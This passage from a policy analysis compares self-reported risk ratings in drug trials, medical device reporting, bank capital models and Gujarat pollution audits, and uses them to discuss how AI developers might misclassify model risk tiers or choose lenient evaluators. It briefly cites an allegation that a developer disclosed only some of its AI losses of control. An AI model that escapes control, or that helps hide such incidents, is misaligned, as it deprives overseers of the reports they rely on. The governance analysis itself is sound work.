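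Some commenters also noted that a sponsor could avoid sending urgent reports by adding a long list of possible harms to the brochure, since events listed there count as "expected". The FDA replied that such lists were inappropriate because they would obscure the risks that matter to doctors. It also required sponsors to keep sending urgent reports about a new reaction until they had updated the brochure. An AI developer has a similar opportunity to avoid reporting when it revises its own capability thresholds.

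### Most urgent reports were uninformative

The 2010 rule does not seem to have reduced the number of reports. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow et al., 2016) examined submissions to the FDA's cancer and blood disease office, which received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or nearly 70 per working day. The number of reports per drug application rose slightly after the rule.

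The FDA researchers also audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and judged only 22, or 14%, informative. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 20%. Only 38 reports passed all three tests, according to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), and 16 of the 38 described "anticipated" events, the FDA's term for harms that are common in such patients even without the drug.

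More than half of the reports (54%) described expected events. This is surprising, because checking a brochure usually takes much less medical judgement than working out what caused a death. Some of these reports may have been legitimate, since the FDA can ask a sponsor to keep reporting a known reaction to monitor how often it occurs. But the agency is unlikely to have asked for most of them.

The audit has other limits. Cancer patients are often very ill, so the share of uninformative reports may be lower in trials with healthier people. The FDA staff who had to read the reports also decided which ones counted as informative.

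Uninformative reports also take up other people's time. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting Rule* (2022), the FDA's Robert Temple called such reports "a waste of everybody's time". If a report goes to 100 investigators and each spends 15 minutes on it, they spend 25 hours in total. If 86% of reports are uninformative, more than 21 of every 25 hours are wasted.

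The agency has kept trying to reduce them. It issued guidance in 2012. In 2015 it drafted advice on comparing groups of patients, which it revised in 2021 and finalised only in December 2025. FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2025) and a companion document for sponsors replaced the 2012 guidance. The sponsors' document recommends ways to compare groups that reduce the need to reveal who received the drug, because revealing this can bias a trial. It also makes allowances for small development programmes and rare diseases.

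Under the new guidance, a needless report also creates more work, because investigators now have to make sure that every urgent report reaches the ethics board that oversees the trial. *How Should Sponsors, Investigators, and IRBs Navigate the FDA's Updated IND Safety Reporting Guidance*, published by WCG, a company that runs such boards, includes a question from a contractor that had previously sent in a report only if it led to a change in the study. The boards do most of the extra reading, so sponsors have little additional reason to hold back reports.

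### Death, injury or malfunction

Device makers must usually report within 30 days of learning that a product may have killed or seriously injured someone, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The reports go into MAUDE, a public FDA database. Schneider (2025) writes in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that more than 95% of them come from manufacturers.

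The maker has to choose a category for each report, and *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* summarises the definitions. "Death" applies if the device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, or if the cause of death is unknown. "Injury" covers life-threatening harm, permanent damage and harm that needs medical treatment to prevent either. "Malfunction" means that the device failed to perform as specified. The maker has to report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt.

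Suppose an infusion pump stops overnight and the patient using it dies the same night. The maker should report the event as a death if nobody knows the cause, or as a malfunction if an autopsy finds that the cause was unrelated to the pump.

### Deaths under milder headings

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, searched the FDA's MAUDE database for deaths filed under other categories. They used software to look for phrases such as "patient expired" in reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020. The software found 290,141 reports with such phrases, of which 151,145 were in the death category. They then read a random sample of 1,000 of the rest, along with others chosen by search term, to find out how many described a death.

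They estimated that 23% did, or about 31,552 reports. Adding these to the reports already in the death category gives roughly 182,700 reports of deaths, 17% of which were in other categories. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, wrote that 23% of reports about patients who died were in other categories, but the correct figure is 17%.

The 17% could be too high, because the researchers counted any death mentioned in the text, and some of those patients may have died of causes unrelated to the device. It could also be too low, because a text search can't find deaths that the text doesn't mention.

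A smaller study looked at two heart devices, the Sapien 3 replacement valve and MitraClip, which repairs a leaking valve. CTSNet's *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events Database* reports that 17.5% of Sapien 3 deaths and 24.7% of MitraClip deaths were filed under the wrong heading. The Sapien 3 figure is almost the same as the figure for all devices, so the problem is not confined to a few obscure products.

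The category matters because, as Lalani and colleagues point out, death is the only one in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. MassDevice's *Study: Abbott, Edwards may have mislabeled hundreds of patient deaths* adds that the agency's analysts may not be able to review all the lower-priority reports. A manufacturer that files a death as a "malfunction" therefore makes it more likely that no official will read the report.

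Companies also sometimes file reports under a category that is too severe. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about medical devices that use AI and found only two in the death category, both about the same brand of glucose monitor. According to the text of both reports, the death was unrelated to the device. Two reports are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

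### Late reports

A company can also put an event in the right category but report it late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered 4.4 million first reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

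Makers sent 71% of the reports on time and 13.5% late. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the maker had learned of the event. The remaining 15.5% of all reports had missing or impossible dates. BMJ Group announced in its press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but more than half of these were the reports with missing or impossible dates, some of which may have been on time.

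If companies delayed the worst news on purpose, reports of deaths should be late more often than reports of malfunctions. The counts in the press release point the other way:

| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

These shares are minimums, because the totals include undated reports. They also depend on how makers categorized their own reports, so a late report that described a death but was labeled "malfunction" would count as a late malfunction report. Still, the shares give no sign that makers were especially slow to report deaths.

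Drug companies showed the opposite pattern. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that just under 10% of manufacturers' urgent reports missed the 15-day deadline, and that reports of deaths were more likely to be late. In Minnesota Daily's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, Karaca-Mandic said that an investigation can take longer than 15 days, but that at the other extreme firms might be selectively withholding bad news. Under either explanation, we would expect more delay for deaths, because they probably take longer to investigate and do more damage to a product.

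Three companies sent more than half of the late device reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that it had not held back customers' complaints. If so, the company did not hide known dangers, but it had held the relevant records for up to two years without recognising what they contained. This resembles under-investigation, and the company made the reports only because of the later review.

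In another case, a single glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, or about 42,000. Its maker sent other reports on time throughout the period, but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. It may have searched its files because of the recall, or it may have held the reports back until the problem was about to become public anyway. Everhart's team could not establish motives.

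The evidence against Philips is stronger. The company recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. An investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica, cited by MedTech Dive, found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

### Reports the public could not see

For years the FDA also let some device makers send certain reports to a separate, non-public database, under a programme called alternative summary reporting. Makers could summarise problems that the agency considered well understood, which saved work on both sides. Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* quotes the heart-device researchers calling the system a "hidden database". The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published its records, but Lown Institute's *Reports Of Patients' Deaths Linked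 To Heart Devices Lurk Below Radar* describes another system through which the agency was still filing thousands of death reports out of public view.

The companies had permission to use the summary programme, so their use of it is not evidence that they broke the rules. But a surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a device would have missed the reports in the other database and could have thought the device safer than it was. Researchers who used MAUDE to measure how often a device failed would have undercounted failures for the same reason.

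California's AI law creates a similar split between the published assessments of new models and the internal-use summaries that go to a state office.

### Why both errors occur

Part of the contrast between drugs and devices comes from the studies' methods. Jarow and colleagues read reports that sponsors had sent, so they could find unnecessary reports but not missing ones. Lalani and colleagues looked for deaths in reports filed outside the death category, so they could find reports whose category was too mild but not those whose category was too severe. The 86% and 17% figures therefore don't show that drug companies are cautious and device makers evasive.

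The two groups have different incentives, however. If a trial sponsor fails to report a real danger, participants may die, the FDA can halt the trial and families can sue. A needless report takes some staff time. If that time cost $500 and a missing report cost $1 million on average, the sponsor would save money by reporting any event with more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of being reportable. In the payoff model, a high rating costs the sponsor almost nothing, as it does for many of the Californian businesses that post needless cancer warnings.

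The regulation makes over-reporting even less risky for sponsors, because it lets them deny that a report is an admission that the drug caused the harm. Mezher reports that Jarow and colleagues named liability as one of the main barriers to better reports. Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* describes Jarow as also complaining that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

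A device maker must send a report whichever of the three headings it chooses. But filing a death under "malfunction" may spare the company a review, and filing it under "death" has no comparable advantage. A company could therefore report every incident and still have a reason to choose mild headings.

Unclear rules could also explain the needless drug reports. Jarow and colleagues blamed vague thresholds for group comparisons and differences between countries' rules, as well as liability. In the interview study *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, British trial staff described similar inconsistencies. The 2010 rule offers a partial test of this explanation, because it clarified the definition but left the incentives largely unchanged. Reports didn't fall, which is consistent with sponsors protecting themselves. However, the advice on comparing groups was still a draft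 at the end of 2015, so some confusion remained.

Temple thought anxiety about leaving something out was part of the problem, but his main explanation was that the judgement is difficult, especially for a small company without safety experts. Both explanations may apply to the same company, since someone who can't tell whether an event is reportable will report it if that is the safer mistake. Lack of skill alone would produce errors in both directions, and only the difference in penalties explains why a confused sponsor would lean towards reporting. An audit comparing large and small sponsors could help to separate the two explanations.

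Missing information is a weaker excuse for errors in the device reports. Makers often don't know why a patient died, but the FDA's instructions tell them to choose "death" in that case. If the errors came from honest ignorance, too many reports should have ended up in the death category.

The mild headings may still not have been deliberate. The people who chose them also wrote in the text that the patient had died, which a company determined to hide a death would be unlikely to do. The company might have been betting that nobody would read the text, but an employee who thought of the event as a broken pump could have chosen the same heading without intending to hide the death. Strategy is a better explanation for the unnecessary drug reports, where self-protection is legal and takes little effort, than for the deaths filed under mild headings.

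### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

Clinical reports mostly describe events that have already happened, whereas an AI risk tier is a forecast of what a model could do. Lalani and colleagues could tell that a report was in the wrong category when it also contained the words "patient expired". A system card has no equivalent phrase that would show that a low-rated model could help someone build a weapon. The medical error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI models are in the wrong tier.

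Some medical reporting duties resemble AI risk ratings because they require a judgment about future harm. A device maker reporting a malfunction judges what could happen if it recurred, and trial sponsors must urgently report laboratory or animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people. The studies of late and misfiled reports apply more directly to AI incidents than to ratings, because incidents have also already happened. California has alleged a similar reporting failure, that OpenAI publicly disclosed only some of its losses of control.

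The FDA's choice of which reports to read is also relevant to AI. If officials examine only the models that developers place in the top risk tier, a developer that wants to avoid examination has a reason to rate its model one tier lower. Spot checks of lower-rated models would weaken that incentive, as spot checks of malfunction reports would for device manufacturers.

The FDA's experience with "cannot be ruled out" applies only partly to AI. The agency worried about volume because one office was already receiving more than 17,000 urgent reports a year. A leading AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so officials have time to read a precautionary rating for each. The critics' other objection applies more strongly to AI, because a company can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and officials learn nothing from a standard that every model meets. The FDA uses different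 terms for an event that followed treatment, a reaction that the drug may have caused and one that it did cause. A single AI risk tier often covers both models that might have an ability and models that do.

AI developers also have less reason to over-report than drug sponsors do. Sponsors send urgent reports routinely, and a report is not an admission. An AI developer that gives its model a high rating may have to delay the release, and in its complaint against OpenAI, California uses the company's knowledge of the danger against it. Where a high rating has such consequences, the many needless warnings from drug trials are a poor guide to what developers will do.

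## Natural and field experiments: banks that rate their own risk and auditors paid by those they audit

An inspector who finds a wrong rating can seldom tell whether the company made a mistake or acted in its own interest. To find out, the inspector would need to know how the same company would have rated the same product if it had had no stake in the result. Economists have approximated this comparison in studies of banking and pollution control, and in laboratory experiments.

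In a natural experiment, a change in the law or an accident of timing gives similar companies different incentives, and researchers compare what the companies do. In a field experiment, the researchers assign the incentives, usually by lottery. Suppose two groups of equally skilled companies rate similar products, and a high rating costs money in only one group. If 20% of companies rate too low when a high rating costs nothing, honest error should produce about the same share in the other group. If 45% of that group rate too low, the cost of a high rating explains the extra 25 points.

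This reasoning works only if the two groups are alike. A lottery makes them alike on average, but a change in the law may not. Even a perfect comparison gives only the average effect, so it can't identify which companies skewed their ratings.

### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks tend to regard capital as an expensive way to fund loans, so they prefer lower capital requirements. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, agrees on minimum standards that its members write into their own rules.

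Under the committee's first standard, from 1988, a bank generally needed capital worth 8% of a loan to a company, however shaky the company was. This gave banks a reason to pick riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own risk estimates if a supervisor approved their models. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. The bank then needs capital of

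loan × risk weight × 8%.

Under the old fixed risk weight of 100%, a bank needs €8 million of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 million. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, put the median estimated probability of default for German corporate loans at 0.38%, which gives a weight of about 65% and a requirement of €5.2 million. If the correct estimate was 0.54%, the bank should have held €6.1 million, so an error of 0.16 percentage points lowers its capital requirement by about €0.9 million.

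Banks have to revalidate each approved model every year and adjust it if defaults don't match the estimates, which limits their discretion. But many banks run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and loan officers can overrule a result they consider unreasonable.

### The same German firm at two banks

German banks moved to the new rules one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. For several years, a large bank therefore had some loans for which its estimates set the capital requirement and others for which it reported estimates that had no effect on capital. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to study 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. They looked for firms borrowing from two of these banks at once, where the estimate affected capital at one bank but not at the other.

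Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default in the next year, but the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they were used to set capital requirements.

The averages for all the loans show the same pattern:

| | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Estimate has no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
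| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks slightly overestimated default rates when nothing depended on their estimates, but set them far too low when the estimates affected how much capital they needed. If they had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

The interest rates are the hardest figures for the banks to explain. A bank that honestly thought a group of loans was safer should have charged less for them, but the banks charged more. But Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment schedules and firms' accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 observations.

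The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Required capital rises most steeply with estimated risk for the safest borrowers, and among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06% when the actual rate was 0.53%. Honest error would explain some of this, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts the accidentally low estimates in the bottom group. But if honest error were the only cause, the top group would contain the accidentally high estimates, and fewer of its loans would default than estimated. Defaults there were instead 1.2 times as high as estimated.

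Banks short of capital also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm in the same year. The bias reversed among loans from the banks with the most capital.

The study's weak point is that loans did not move in random order. Supervisors approved the better models first, but that should have made the estimates used for regulation more accurate, so it is unlikely to explain the result. A "winner's curse" is a more serious rival explanation. If three banks honestly put a firm's risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, the bank with the 1% estimate can offer the best terms and wins the loan, so only its estimate enters the records. Recorded estimates will then be too low on average even if no bank deliberately understated the risk.

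Behn and colleagues concede that they can't exclude a winner's curse. The bias came mainly from new loans, and estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when their portfolios moved to the new rules. A winner's curse would explain that pattern, but so would banks knowing that a supervisor would notice a sudden drop. The interest rates fit the second explanation better. Either way, the new rules left the banks with less capital than regulators intended. The researchers do not allege fraud.

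Only the largest banks could afford the modelling systems. Their lending grew about 9% relative to lending by banks that kept the fixed weights, so a rule that relied on self-rating also helped big banks take business from small ones.

### Fifteen banks rate the same borrowers

American regulators collect data on large loans that several banks share. Each of the biggest banks reports its own estimate of the borrower's default risk, so researchers can compare different banks' ratings of the same borrower in the same quarter. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares these ratings for 15 banks from 2010 to 2013.

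The banks' estimates for the same loans differed widely. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median of the banks that shared its loans, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%.

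Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. This makes it less likely that low-capital banks are simply run by optimists, who see less risk and so hold less capital. The link was also stronger for loans to private firms than for loans to public ones, about which rivals and supervisors can find more information. In a test of only eight banks, low-capital banks' risk estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, which suggests that their loan officers may have known things the reported estimates left out.

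The main weakness is that the researchers measured disagreement between banks but did not track which loans defaulted, so the low-capital banks may have been right and their peers too pessimistic. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet officially set their capital. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), still concluded that banks under-report risk in response to capital constraints.

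*Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used similar supervisory data and traced part of the disagreement between banks to differences in their credit models and access to private information. The spread from −25% to +69% therefore cannot all be attributed to strategy.

### Trading losses that came too often

Banks also estimate the risk of the securities they trade. A common measure is value at risk, the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should lose more than its estimate on an average of about 0.63 days a quarter. These days are called "exceptions".

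This benchmark is useful because it does not depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that takes large risks and reports them honestly will report a large number, and will exceed it no more often than a cautious bank exceeds its smaller one.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with a sample average of 0.54. By the researchers' rough estimate, such a bank under-reported its risk by about 20%.

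The penalty for being caught was fairly mild. A bank needed capital of roughly three times its value at risk, and the multiplier rose in steps to four if it had ten or more exceptions in a year. Suppose the honest figure for the capital calculation is $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital. A bank that reports $80 million needs only $240 million. If it later incurs the highest multiplier, it needs $320 million. That is $20 million more than if it had reported honestly, and it has to raise the extra capital only later, when doing so may be easier. The main deterrents were closer supervision and, in extreme cases, losing permission to use its own model.

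Begley and colleagues ran a second test using the rule that closer supervision began at a bank's fifth exception in a year. A bank with a clean record has a strong reason to stay below five, while one about to reach five anyway has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks on course to reach five had 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for banks slightly below the threshold.

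That difference is large, but the researchers had only 24 observations of banks in the first group, even before they narrowed the comparison to those near the line. Banks with more past exceptions may also simply have worse models. The main result is open to a similar objection, because many of the exceptions happened in 2007–2009, when badly prepared banks could have lost capital and been surprised by markets at the same time. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them, but banks that were unprepared only for this crisis could still have skewed the result. The threshold test was meant to address that problem, but 24 observations are too few to resolve it.

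Before the crisis, banks probably overstated their risk. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, about a seventh of the expected number. Capital was easier to obtain then, and a high estimate helped them avoid supervisors' attention. The same rule seems to have led banks to report cautiously in calm years and optimistically in a crisis. If AI developers behave similarly, cautious ratings from years when caution did them little harm would be a poor guide to how they will rate a model when the stakes are high.

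A bank can lower its reported risk without entering a false number. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected information on how banks build their risk models, including the simulation method and the amount of past data they use, and found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A bank can defend each of these choices to a supervisor, much as an AI developer can defend its choice of tests.

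### A floor under the banks' models

Regulators eventually limited how much a bank can gain from its own model. The final part of the Basel III standards, agreed in 2017, includes an "output floor". It stops a bank's modelled requirement from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give, according to Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*. If the standard method requires €10 billion and the bank's models give €6 billion, the bank must hold €7.25 billion. The package also sets minimum values for some of the estimates that go into the models.

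The floor works even if supervisors never detect a biased estimate, because it limits how much a bank can gain from the bias. But a bank with genuinely safe loans also has to hold the extra capital, and a bank already at the floor saves nothing by making its model more accurate.

The output floor was in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025 (Basel Committee, 2025). Britain has postponed its version of the standards to January 2027, according to JD Supra. American regulators published their own proposals in March 2026 and rejected the output floor, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes the dilemma this created for the EU. European banks already have to apply the floor, with temporary relief, while some of their American competitors may never face it.

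The EU is now considering changes to the output floor. Making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026). On 1 December, a senior official at France's bank regulator called for reform of the floor, arguing that supervisors' reviews and repairs of the models had already dealt with unjustified differences between banks (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*).

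The official could be right. The German data end in 2012 and the American loan data in 2013. The European Central Bank's review of banks' models, which involved more than 200 on-site examinations, began later, in 2017. But smaller differences between banks would show only that their estimates agree. Checking their accuracy would require comparing them with later defaults, as Behn and colleagues did.

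### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The bank studies rely on differences in regulation that the researchers did not control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan were able to assign auditors' incentives at random. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor, paid the bill and could hire someone else next year. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system:

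- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Technicians went back to a random selection of plants and repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining plants kept the old system, under which auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the legal limit. Faulty instruments or careless staff would have produced errors on both sides of the limit, so the bunching is strong evidence that auditors were altering readings to suit their clients.

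Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems were also less likely to do so under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution properly.

The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its toughest penalties. Honest reports mattered because the regulator read them and could penalize the plants.

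Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The repeat checks may have produced nearly all of the improvement, and who paid may hardly have mattered. Auditors may also have become honest because a plant could no longer dismiss them. The fixed fee was higher than what plants usually paid, which may have let auditors do a proper job for the first time. The accuracy bonus started later, but by then the auditors had a year's experience of the repeat checks, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate the bonus's effect either. A government that copied only the central pool would be adopting a measure that the researchers never tested on its own.

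### Do people infer bad news from silence?

Disclosure theory predicts that a company gains nothing by hiding a bad result, because everyone will assume the worst. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*

One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for an accurate guess, and senders earned more for a high guess, whatever the actual number was. In theory, as with Grossman's box of apples, every sender whose number is above 1 reveals it, so silence can only mean a 1.

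Senders did reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, so senders with low numbers benefited from staying silent. For example, suppose that senders with a 1 or a 2 always stay silent and the rest always speak. The best guess after silence is 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 rates the silent senders a full point too high on average.

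Receivers did better when they learned the true number after each round. With enough of this feedback they became more sceptical, and senders revealed more.

In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same researchers no longer let senders stay silent. Senders had to report their number truthfully but could present it as a long string of figures that the receiver had to add up. They chose a needlessly complicated report more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes. A rule that forces companies to publish everything may therefore achieve less than it seems to if they can publish it in a form that few people can understand.

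These were small games for modest sums, and a regulator with technical staff should do better than a volunteer with a minute to think. But the volunteers had one advantage, because they knew that the sender had a number to hide, while officials may not know whether a developer ran a test.

### Few developers and rare disasters

Banks can misjudge risk thousands of times, and researchers can count the errors. Behn and colleagues had nearly 240,000 observations of loans under the new rules alone. A trading desk's results test its risk estimate every working day, so a bank that should have two or three exceptions a year (days when losses exceed the estimate) but keeps having five will soon attract attention.

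Nobody can check the risk of an AI catastrophe this way. Suppose each of a developer's models has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and the developer reports 0.5%. After ten models have each been in use for five years, the chance that none has contributed to a catastrophe is about 61% at the true rate and 78% at the reported one. Fifty model-years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone decide which rate was right, and a catastrophe could happen while they waited for more evidence.

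The direction of the bias in the German estimates is therefore a better guide to AI developers' ratings than the 22–29% gap, which can't show how far developers distort theirs. Banks understated their risk even though regulators had written the formula, approved the models and could compare the results with actual defaults. AI developers write their own scales and face fewer checks, so it would be surprising if the same pressure didn't affect them. But a bank with little capital almost always gains from a lower estimate, whereas an AI developer sometimes gains from a high rating. The bank studies therefore support a prediction of under-classification only where a high rating is against the developer's interests.

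The design used by Plosser and Santos may apply to AI better than their numbers do, because it doesn't depend on disasters having occurred. Several evaluators could rate the same AI model, and researchers could compare the ratings from evaluators the developer pays with the ratings from those it doesn't. With only a few models a year, researchers would still need many evaluators or many years to detect a modest bias, and they couldn't tell from disagreement alone who was right.

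The Gujarat experiment is the closest match for outside audits of AI. Illinois will require an annual audit but lets the developer hire the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Repeat checks might be easier for AI, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while smoke from a chimney changes from day to day. But AI audits lack other advantages that Gujarat had: a numerical limit for each pollutant, standard instruments and enough audit firms to assign by lottery. An AI evaluator has to judge whether a model meets a vaguely worded threshold and often needs the developer's help to run the tests, and only a few organisations can do the work. If those organisations also hope for other contracts from the same developers, paying them from a central pool would remove only part of their dependence on the companies they audit.

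The laboratory evidence on silence probably applies to AI more strongly than the experiments' small stakes suggest. Receivers learned to distrust silence by repeatedly finding out what the sender had hidden. Officials who read a system card with a missing result seldom find out what the developer knew, so they have little chance to learn the same lesson.

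## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Some safeguards make a company's rating more accurate, and others limit the harm when officials rely on an inaccurate one. The table ranks eight safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they work.

| Rank | Safeguard | Error it mainly targets | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Under-classification | A field experiment in another industry |
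| 2 | Independent re-testing before a designation | Over-classification, and precautionary ratings that officials take as proof | Repeat checks in the same experiment; government tests of AI models |
| 3 | Limited protection for prompt, honest self-reports | Under-classification and late reports | An amnesty for chemical companies, with no comparison group |
| 4 | Penalties for exaggeration and under-investigation as well as for low ratings | All three | Economic theory; reporting patterns in other industries |
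| 5 | Common thresholds across companies | Thresholds that companies move to suit a model | Mixed results from chemicals and banking |
| 6 | Written reasons, appeal and expiry dates for designations | Mistaken designations, and low ratings from fear of them | Court cases; economic theory |
| 7 | A rule that officials treat equally capable models alike | Low ratings from fear of being singled out | One case; economic theory |
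| 8 | A citation rule for officials | Misreadings of a rating | Documents that show the problem but not the cure |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside AI, so even the top-ranked safeguard has only moderate support. The ranking ignores cost. The citation rule ranks last because nobody has tested it, but it would cost almost nothing, so governments could reasonably adopt it first.

### Auditors the developer neither chooses nor pays

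One safeguard is for a public body to assign an auditor to each developer by lottery and pay the auditor from a pool that all the developers fund. An auditor who can't lose the client has less reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, auditors under a similar system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, although the repeat checks that came with the system may have caused much of the reduction.

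Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying the evaluators from a common industry fund.

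The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn is weaker. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that evaluators could also certify themselves, and quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Banning payment by result would not prevent this, because a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor the next year.

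An auditor's independence is also of little use if the company decides what the auditor sees. In his September letter, which relied on a New York Times report, Senator Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of an outside audit that summer by restricting the auditors' access, including their access to data. He asked OpenAI whether it had denied the auditors anything they requested (Senator Blumenthal's office). If the report was right, a lottery and a central fund would not have fixed the problem, because the auditors would also have needed a legal right to the records.

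In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring companies to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices and risk controls, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. But an embedded evaluator who depends on the company for future work could become reluctant to upset it, so an audit law needs to protect evaluators' independence as well as give them access.

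The money involved is small by the industry's standards. A House discussion draft from June would have had the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license auditors and authorised $100 million a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A tenth of that, split among five leading developers, would be $2 million a year for each. The security risk is probably a bigger drawback, since every auditor with access to an unguarded model adds a person who could leak it or lose it to a thief.

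There may also be too few qualified auditors for a meaningful lottery. If only three organisations can do the work and all three know the developers well, choosing one at random adds little independence. The government could instead do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals, argues that with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch. It would work well for a company on ordinary terms with the government, but Anthropic, which spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court, would have had some reason to doubt that a government auditor was neutral.

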